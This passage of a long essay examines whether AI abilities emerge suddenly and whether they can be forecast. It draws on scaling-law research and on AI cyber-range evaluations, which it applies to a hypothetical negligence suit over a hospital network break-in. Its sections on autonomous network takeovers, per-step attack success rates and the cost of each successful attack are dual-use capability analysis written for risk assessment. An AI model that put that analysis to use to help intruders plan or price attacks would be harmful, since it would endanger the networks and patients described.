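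The jump seems to come from the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the place in the first sequence that the model needed to copy from. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this mattered by inserting the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed.

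They then built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct pattern in advance. On these tasks, the loss itself stayed level for a long time and then dropped. When they nudged the attention heads towards the correct pattern, the plateau almost disappeared. Longer inputs made the pattern harder to find, and beyond a certain length the models made no progress in 10,000 steps.

These artificial tasks matter because the Pythia charts show probability on a linear axis. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is invisible there, although it cuts the loss from 9.2 to 4.6. Some of the flat stretch before a jump might therefore include progress that would be visible in a plot of the loss. This is the reverse of the complaint about axes at the start of this section.

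Each Pythia result also comes from a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the same task, the jumps came at different times, so a benchmark with many prompts would show a more gradual improvement. They favour a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Under this hypothesis, models learn a great many small skills, each suddenly, and the overall loss falls smoothly because they learn the skills at different times.

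It is unclear whether all this holds for larger models. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their models have fewer than a billion parameters and that their tasks are elementary. They found that larger models learn the patterns earlier on average, but *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which followed Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, reports that the trend does not continue. On the task with two people, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and those with 6.9 and 12 billion were about as slow as one with 160 million.

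Even smaller experiments add little evidence. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained one model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and found a sudden change in its vocabulary that the loss curves did not show. They tracked several measures, so the result may be partly due to chance, as with the BIG-Bench curves.

The largest model in these controlled experiments, trained by Du and colleagues, has 32 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion for PaLM in 2022. None of the experiments involves a long task that requires using tools, such as breaking into a network.

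### Gradual change across thousands of models

The best evidence against sharp jumps comes from a much larger collection of models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. This was a public ranking on the website Hugging Face, which ran the same tests on every model submitted. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of its results in *Breaking Myths in LLM Scaling and Emergent Abilities with a Comprehensive Statistical Analysis*. According to Berti and colleagues, one set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and the other covered 4,569 models on six harder ones. The second set covers nearly all of the leaderboard's final version, which had results for 4,576 models when it closed in March 2025, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

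None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores changed continuously with model size, following wave-like or U-shaped curves. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder benchmarks, scores declined at the largest model sizes. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

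Sample size is one reason to take this seriously. In an earlier preprint on the first set, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) complain that studies of language models typically compare between three and 30 of them, so few that one odd model can produce a jump. The result also counts against the view that thresholded metrics always produce jumps, because the leaderboard mostly marked answers right or wrong and the curves were still gradual.

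But the method was not well suited to finding a jump. Sun and Wang used generalized additive mixed models, which fit a smooth curve to the data while allowing for differences between groups. Such a curve would turn a sudden step into a slope, though the slope should still be steep if the step came at the same model size in every family. The result is therefore evidence against a single size threshold shared by all models, but much weaker evidence against thresholds that differ between families.

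In the first set of models, 63 percent were fine-tuned, meaning that someone had trained an existing model further, and 54 percent used the Llama design. Only about 2 percent had more than 35 billion parameters. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which uses an archived version of the same leaderboard, reports that about 2 percent of models came from the official accounts of major developers. The thousands of entries therefore represent far fewer independent attempts to train a model, and the models differ in many ways besides size.

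*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* finds that all six of the easier benchmarks in the leaderboard's first version had stopped separating the best models by the last period studied. It also finds that extra computing power brought little or no gain on any except MMLU. The likely reasons are that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into the training data. Either could flatten a curve that would otherwise have risen steeply.

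Even without these problems, the leaderboard could not show whether abilities appear suddenly within a single family of models. Pooling thousands of separately trained models has much the same effect as averaging over seeds. If each family acquires an ability suddenly but at a different size, the pooled curve will still be gradual, while a developer watching only its own family will see a jump.

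## If the curve is smooth, could the ability have been predicted?

Researchers drew the smooth curves in the last two sections using models that already existed. The developer in the hospital case never ran its break-in test on the new model, so a smooth curve helps the patient only if the three earlier models gave the engineers a reason to run it. That requires a forecast from the smaller models alone. Researchers can now forecast some benchmark scores to within a few percentage points, but mainly on tasks where smaller models already do better than chance.

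### A good fit is not a forecast

A curve can fit the scores of existing models and still mispredict the next model's score. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with copies saved throughout its training. They fitted curves to the scores of copies from the first 80,000 training steps, then used those curves to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far along. One curve predicted the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from the model's loss. It accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the early scores, but its forecast was off by 9 points. Another curve, based on a different measure, fitted the early scores about as well and was off by only 0.3 points, so nobody could have told from the early scores which curve to trust.

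This was a backtest, in which researchers hide results they already have and try to predict them. Backtests are much better evidence of predictability than a curve fitted to all the data, though researchers can still favour methods that happen to work. A forecast made before the larger model exists is even better evidence. Hu and colleagues made one in 2023, as did OpenAI.

### How the wrong answers spoil a forecast

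Although loss is so predictable, test scores calculated from a model's probabilities often are not. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the 2023 paper on metrics, investigated why with six other researchers. Their study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), appeared in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

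For every question, they measured how closely a model's result tracked the computing power used to train it. They started with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right option, out of everything it could have written next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this number had a correlation with computing power above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then considered only the options printed on the test:

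$$\text{share of the right option} = \frac{P(\text{right option})}{\text{sum of } P \text{ over all the options}}$$

Only about 40 percent of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The reason is that the share and the mark both depend on the wrong options. In this invented example, three models of increasing size answer a question with two options:

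| Model | Probability of right option | Loss on right option | Probability of wrong option | Share of right option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05 | 0.67 | Right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.67 | Right |

The loss falls by 0.69 from each model to the next, so the next value is easy to predict. The mark goes from right to wrong and back again because the medium model gives the wrong option a higher probability than the right one. To forecast the mark, a researcher would also have to forecast the probability of the wrong option. That is hard, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that models giving the right option the same probability could differ by many orders of magnitude in the probabilities they gave the wrong ones. They also argue that averaging over many questions does not cancel out these fluctuations.

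This weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, was hardly more predictable than the right option's share of the probability, because it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore smooth a curve without making it much easier to extrapolate.

The study measures correlations among finished models and makes no forecasts. It also covers only multiple-choice tests, and an intruder in a hospital network does not choose from a list of options. A similar effect may occur whenever a plausible wrong command competes with the right one, but the study did not test this.

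### How accurate the forecasts are

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Sudden improvements are especially hard to forecast because a curve fitted to small models, however carefully, does not apply to the large ones.

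The 39 percent is the share of tasks whose existing results followed a simple curve, so it does not mean that 39 percent of forecasts would come true. The figure also depends on how the experiments were set up. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a trend in their own setting before relying on it.

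A team at Apple got better results later that year. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted accuracy directly from computing power:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here *Q* is accuracy (rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero), *C* is the computing power used in training, and *A* and *α* are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. In a backtest on models trained with up to 6.7 times more computing power, the average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, the maths problems on which Du and colleagues had found a tipping point. Predicting the loss first and then the accuracy from the loss gave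 errors more than twice as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, since lower scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of computing power, which differed between tasks. All three earlier models in the hospital case scored zero, so this method would have had no scores to fit a curve to.

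Forecasts also depend on the training data. When the Apple team trained only on general web text, performance on code and maths stayed at chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier findings that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they are trained on the same data, even if nobody could have named those capabilities in advance. Those findings help little when a new model's loss is lower than any before, or when the data change. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) switched the data partway through training and found that the relationship between ordinary loss and test performance shifted abruptly. The relationship stayed steady when they instead measured loss on text they had generated to cover particular skills.

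A developer can also miss a trend through lack of effort. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law even for the loss, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. Their smallest models had 4 million parameters and each took less than an hour to train on a single chip, so this kind of care need not cost much.

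### Forecasting from a record of zeros

A developer whose models all score zero needs a more sensitive measurement. Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling can provide one. They also showed that if loss on each token follows a scaling law, the success rate should follow this formula:

$$\text{success rate} = e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are positive numbers that depend on the task. Under this formula, multiplying *N* by a given factor always reduces the negative logarithm of the model's success rate by the same fraction.

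Suppose each of the three earlier models in the hospital case was four times larger than the one before, and that the smallest could break in once in 100,000 attempts and the second once in 1,000. The negative natural logarithms of these success rates are 11.5 and 6.9, a fall of 40 percent. If the same percentage fall continues with each model, the third succeeds 1.6 percent of the time and the new one about 8 percent. With fifty attempts each, there is a 43 percent chance that all three earlier models would score zero, as they did. The success rates of the first two models would still have been enough to forecast those of the third and the new one.

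Hu and colleagues tested the idea by forecasting a 2.4-billion-parameter model's results before they trained it. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 percent, and the model achieved 5.990 percent. The closeness of the match was probably partly luck, since a simpler version of their method predicted 6.55 percent, and the more detailed version's forecast was about 19 percent too high on a task about guessing films from emoji. The new model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest one they had used for the forecast.

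The formula failed on some tasks. Hu and colleagues studied eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in up to 100,000 tries. The researchers suggest that the faster growth may occur because a model can contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and one that is weak in small models takes over in larger ones. They admit that they have barely tested this.

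OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval across a much larger gap, using models trained with about 1,000 times less computing power, according to Krajewski and colleagues. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities. But it wrote that knowing a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment", a passage that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. So by 2023 at least one major developer considered such forecasts useful for safety.

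Repeated sampling is practical for short programming problems, which a computer can check in moments. It would take far more work for break-ins, where each attempt may involve many steps and someone has to reset the network afterwards. The proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues avoid this problem because the model does not have to attempt the task. The researchers feed it an expert's written solution and record how highly it ranked each token the expert wrote, given the tokens before it. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still rank the tokens in the crucial steps highly. The researchers calculate 80 scores from these records and choose the one that best predicts later training from earlier training.

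In the forecasts for OLMo-3-7B, this method had an average error of 2.4 points over ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of training, but it gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. All the results come from one training run of one model, so they do not show that the method can use a small model to forecast a larger one. Patel and colleagues did not test it on tasks that require an AI agent, and they did not forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems. An engineer could feed a model the record of an expert breaking into a practice network, but we don't know how well the result would predict a real break-in.

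Berti and colleagues report a similarly mixed finding in their survey, that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Most of these forecasts concern models that have only been pre-trained. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A forecast based only on pre-training loss does not account for this stage.

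In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models mastered both, but this training included no problems that combined them. Qu then tested each model on 150 combined problems, with 64 attempts at each, and every model failed all 9,600 times. After identical reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, but the third got 48 percent of its attempts right.

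Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, the third model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once. This was a sign of the ability, but it appeared only on a different and much larger set of problems. The task is artificial and the models are tiny by current standards, but if 9,600 failures can come before a 48 percent success rate, the 150 failures in the hospital case are weak evidence about a model that went through more reinforcement learning than its predecessors.

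Other results are more encouraging for forecasters. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pre-training loss did better on the puzzles, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Pre-training loss predicted success better after extensive reinforcement learning than before it. Models that had seen more games also improved faster, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths showed the same pattern.

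A developer could therefore include reinforcement learning in its forecasts if it had already run similar experiments. But Shen and colleagues also found that on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously given less than 5 percent, along with that of some wrong moves. Someone who looked only at the model's preferred moves beforehand would have missed those correct moves.

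Some signals available before reinforcement learning predict its results better than others. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models that solve more problems at least once in several attempts generally do better after reinforcement learning. An ordinary test score can mislead. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that training a model for longer on the same worked examples sometimes raises its score before reinforcement learning but lowers its score afterward. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds that existing post-trained models predict which problems a model will improve on better than signals available before post-training. The hospital developer might have learned more from how its earlier models performed after reinforcement learning than from their loss before it.

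### Forecasts by the calendar

Outsiders rarely know how large a new model is or how its developer trained it, so they often plot performance against release dates instead. The research organisation Epoch AI did this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting known software flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

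Someone who had extended that line would have expected Mythos Preview's skill in about November 2026, but it appeared in April. A developer who made that timing error would still have had good reason to test for the skill in April.

However, nobody could have drawn quite the same line before April. Two of the tests that showed the largest gains, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out after the model. Anthropic writes that when the model was released, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to measure it. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on many older tests, which hides differences between strong models much as scores of zero hide differences between weak ones. Some informed observers could still see the general direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked these skills since 2023, described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already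 improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete AISI's beginner tasks.

Epoch AI's chart also plots ability against calendar time, whereas Wei and colleagues define emergence by what happens as models get larger. The models on the chart come from different developers and may differ in their data and reinforcement learning. Suppose a skill improves steadily with every doubling of computing power, and developers normally double their computing power every six months. A company that doubles it twice in six months will be half a year ahead of the trend, without any jump in how the skill depends on scale. The trend over time could also be straight even if there were sudden changes within each company's own models. The seven months therefore do not show whether exploiting software flaws is an emergent ability.

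A developer that tests only an early version of a model may also badly underestimate the version it releases. Epoch AI notes that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version released in April was much stronger.

Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find flaws, which an attacker also needs. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, so extra effort may explain much of the rise. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

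Even with an accurate trend line, the hospital developer might not have known when to worry. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that progress can follow a straight line on a chart and still bring a huge jump in practical impact. Epoch AI's index doesn't mark the score at which a stranger with little technical skill could use a model to get into a hospital's network.

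## What if harm occurs only when the whole task succeeds?

The developer in the hospital case can concede that its earlier models were improving and still object to how the patient uses the 2023 paper. An answer with three of its four digits right can help a scientist understand how models learn addition, but nearly breaking into a hospital's server harms no patient. The thresholded metric may therefore be the right one for tracking injury, even though it misleads the scientist.

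Schaeffer and colleagues do not address this objection. Their introduction mentions dangerous abilities as a reason to worry about sudden jumps, but they tested arithmetic, benchmark questions and images. Developers also define danger partly by complete success. In OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, the top level for hacking is Critical. A model can reach it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model that completes most of the attack does not meet that test. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, at the lower level, High.

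The objection is correct that an injury either happens or does not, but the chance of injury need not have a threshold. For example, the chance that a dam will burst in a given winter can rise a little every year. A developer deciding whether to release a model can judge only the chance of a break-in, because none has happened yet.

### An attack with 20 steps

Suppose an attack needs 20 steps, and a failure at any of them ends it. The chance *P* of completing the attack is the product of the chances at the separate steps, and the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts follows from it:

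$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_{20} \qquad\qquad \text{at least one success} = 1-(1-P)^m$$

If every step has the same chance *p* of success, then *P* is *p* to the power 20. The calculation is the same as for the ten-token answers, with steps in place of tokens.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of completing all 20 | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
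|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 12% | Nearly 100% |

As the per-step success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the chance of a complete attack grows 87-fold, but it stays so low that there is an 85 percent chance that fifty attempts at 0.75 would all fail. At 0.90, one attempt in eight succeeds. As with exact match, the apparent jump is a gradual rise, with the chance of a complete attack reaching about 1 percent at 0.80 and about 4 percent at 0.85.

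Fifty attempts would usually be enough to show that the model at 0.75 gets further than the one at 0.60, averaging three steps instead of one and a half. But three steps out of 20 does not sound alarming, and turning that number into a forecast takes some care. An engineer who had tested only those two models might expect the next one to gain another 0.15 per step, which gives a 12 percent chance of a complete attack. Or they might expect the failure rate at each step to shrink by the same fraction as before, from 0.40 to 0.25 to about 0.16, which gives 3 percent. Both methods are reasonable, but a small difference at each step becomes a nearly fourfold difference over the whole attack. Still, either forecast is at least ten times the current rate.

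The number of attempts matters because the public can use a released model repeatedly. With 10,000 attempts, even the model at 0.60 would have about a 31 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Cost is one limit on the number of attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download. At $85 per attempt, one successful attack would cost an average of about $2.3 million at 0.60 per step, $27,000 at 0.75 and $700 at 0.90. At $1.19 per attempt, one success at 0.75 per step would cost an average of about $375, though DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far into the network than the Claude models.

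### Retries, human help and repeated attempts

The table assumes that all steps are equally hard, success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next, one failure ends the attempt, and there is no other route into the network. The last column also assumes that the attempts are independent. None of these assumptions is realistic, and correcting most of them would raise the figures.

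The biggest correction is for recovery from errors. If a model can detect a failed step and retry it, its chance of completing that step within *r* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*. Help from a person has a similar effect. In the last column below, the model gets one try at each step, but a skilled person can repair up to two failures.

| Chance at each try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries | One try, with a person repairing two failures |
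|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 3% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 28% | 73% | 9% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 82% | 98% | 68% |

At a per-step success rate of 0.60, allowing two extra tries per step matters far more than raising the rate to 0.75. A tester who ends each run at the first mistake could therefore miss most of the danger.

People who attack networks use models as assistants. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. The attackers were using software designed to test defences. According to the NCSC, they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools did give them speed, scale and lower cost. So a model can contribute to harm long before it can complete an attack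 alone. This matters less for the stranger in the hospital case, who had little technical skill and could not have repaired much.

Repeated attempts may help an attacker less than the formula implies. A 12 percent success rate could mean that the model has a 12 percent chance against every network, in which case 100 attempts on one hospital will almost certainly succeed. It could also mean that the model always defeats 12 percent of networks and never defeats the rest. The chance of getting into a randomly chosen hospital then stays at 12 percent however often the attacker tries. Attempts can also build on one another. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model used the progress a different model had already made against a target, which saved time and money.

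Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. But failures of this kind seem to mean that separate tests overestimate it, since multiplying the separate scores would give too high a figure for the whole attack.

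### One step that the model cannot do

Retries don't help with a step the model can never complete. A model that always completes 18 of the 20 steps and never completes the other two has an average of 0.90, the same as in the last row of both tables, but its chance of completing the attack is zero.

When a single step is much harder than the rest, the chance of a complete attack depends almost entirely on that step. Suppose a model has a 0.99 chance at each of 19 steps and a 0.001 chance at the remaining one. It completes the attack 0.08 percent of the time. If its chance at the hard step rises to 0.1, it completes the attack 8 percent of the time, but its average score over all the steps rises by only half a percentage point. A model that improved from 0.90 to 0.99 on each of the 19 easier steps, with no progress on the hard one, would raise its average much more but still fail more than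 999 times in 1,000.

An engineer therefore cannot tell from an average alone whether partial progress is a warning, and also needs to know where the attempts ended. If they ended at many different points and later models got past each of those points more often, complete success was becoming more likely, even if no attempt had yet succeeded. If nearly all of them ended at the same point, improvement elsewhere was weak evidence of immediate danger.

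Such improvement would still show how much depended on that one step. Once the obstacle is gone, a model with a 0.99 chance at each of the other 19 steps completes 83 percent of its attacks, while one with a 0.60 chance completes 0.006 percent. A newer model might learn the missing skill, perhaps suddenly, as the small models in earlier experiments did. An attacker might also find another route or do that step by hand.

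In the hospital case, it matters whether the 150 failures were spread along the chain or all occurred at the password. If they all occurred at the password, the engineers could have given the model a working one and watched what it did next. Developers had reason to think about such testing by 2025. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticised existing tests for lacking any systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack. They proposed examining the chain from end to end to find what those tests had missed.

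### Steps completed and networks taken over

AISI has run the most useful tests of this question. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and gives a model a fixed budget of tokens to attack one without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the whole network.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished in ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten runs. An average increase of six steps therefore accompanied a rise in the takeover rate from zero to 30 percent.

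A gradual change could easily have produced this apparent jump. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would have a chance of about 0.953 of completing each one, and would take over the network in about 22 percent of runs. A model that averaged 22 steps would have a chance of about 0.976 at each one, and would succeed in about 46 percent of runs. Both models did worse than this, which may be because the later steps are harder, or may be luck. A model with a 22 percent success rate has about a 9 percent chance of failing all ten runs, and one with a 46 percent success rate has about a 25 percent chance of succeeding in three or fewer.

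The results for complete takeovers are below. A "planted route" is a way through the network that AISI left for the model to find.

| Simulated network | Planted route? | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
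| Zero Energy | No | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | No | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Some models stalled partway through The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI cautions that a record of completed steps cannot show why. The model may have lacked the skill for one step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

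An obstacle can also disappear quickly. The April version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A developer that had relied on the April failure to conclude that the model could not complete the range would have been wrong within weeks, even though no one had announced a new model.

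A model can also stall because the tester stops too soon. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, argues that testers need large token budgets to find out what recent models can do. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The token budget is one part of elicitation, a tester's effort to draw out a model's best performance. If the hospital developer's engineers allowed only short attempts, some of their 150 zeros may be due more to the budget than to the models' abilities.

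AISI's results on separate tasks support the view that a chain is harder than its parts. The April version of Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level tasks that tested one skill at a time, but took over The Last Ones in only 30 percent of runs. The newer version did even better on separate tasks. It succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, which would each take a human expert at least eight hours, but it took over The Last Ones in only 60 percent of runs.

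Separate tasks are more useful for following progress over time. AISI scores each task as a success or a failure, but because the tasks vary in length, it can estimate the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of a human expert's work. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. So a thresholded metric can produce a gradual curve if the test includes tasks of many lengths. However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than the trend, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

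### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be harder. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network whose design had passed a security review. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models had done so in every completed run. A fault in the test equipment had cut short one other run by GPT-6 Astra.

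GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder reported that in AISI's earlier tests it had nearly completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, an easier network. A high partial score on a network with a planted route did not mean that the model could take over a network without one. But Sol's failures should not have reassured anyone about the next model either. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

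The takeover counts could mean that many steps improved a little or that one obstacle disappeared. If Zero Energy had 20 equally hard steps, raising the success rate at each from 80 to 99 percent would raise the overall success rate from 1 to 82 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some support to the first explanation. On separate challenges in attacking networks, the average success rate was 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On finding and exploiting flaws, it rose from 85 to 100 percent. Sol was already close to the maximum on some of the relevant skills, so anyone with those scores had reason to test the next model on a whole network.

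There is also evidence that earlier models lacked a skill. AISI observed both Astra models doing what it called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen any model do in its ranges before. If beating Zero Energy required such research, good scores on familiar tasks would have been a poor guide to the result. Both explanations may be partly right.

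Professional model testers misjudged the timing. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests on other simulated networks, had reported that leading models could complete a fair share of attack tasks but were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Their results varied widely from run to run, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the initial break-in. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only five months later, though on a different network, so comparing the results does not give an exact measure of progress. Despite misjudging the timing, AISI had seen enough partial success to think a harder test worth building, as had the *AgentCyberRange*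 researchers.

Both Astra models succeeded every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Constantin gives its median time for a successful run as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The difference matters for an attacker who can pay for only a few attempts.

The test conditions limit what these results show about real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are another obstacle for attackers in public use. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. Thesis9 reports that AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from an existing foothold and plans to test the break-in and the later steps separately. The network had automated security controls but no cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. However,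 the models had no internet access, which made the task harder. AISI describes the results as a floor for what the models can do.

Zero Energy also had no security team to detect and respond to intruders, so the models could succeed without much skill at avoiding detection. That skill hardly changed between the two generations. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent. If an attack on a defended network required one successful evasion at about that rate, the chance of completing it would roughly halve. If it required one at each of 20 steps, almost no attempt would succeed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy in every completed run but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so end-to-end success depends on the target.

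The hospital in the invented case had a badly protected server, so in that respect it resembles The Last Ones more than Zero Energy. Complete takeovers of The Last Ones, the easier network, rose from none to three and then to six in ten runs, while those of Zero Energy went from none to all. A developer that tested only against a hardened network could therefore see only failures while its models were becoming able to take over weaker networks. However, the stranger started outside the hospital's network, whereas AISI's models started both tests with access to the inside.

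## What does negligence law require a developer to foresee, and as of when?

The hospital developer could lose the case even if it is right that nobody could have predicted which of its models would first break into a network. Courts ask whether a reasonable developer would have anticipated harm of this general kind and taken more care. They seldom require anyone to foresee when a danger will appear or exactly how it will cause harm.

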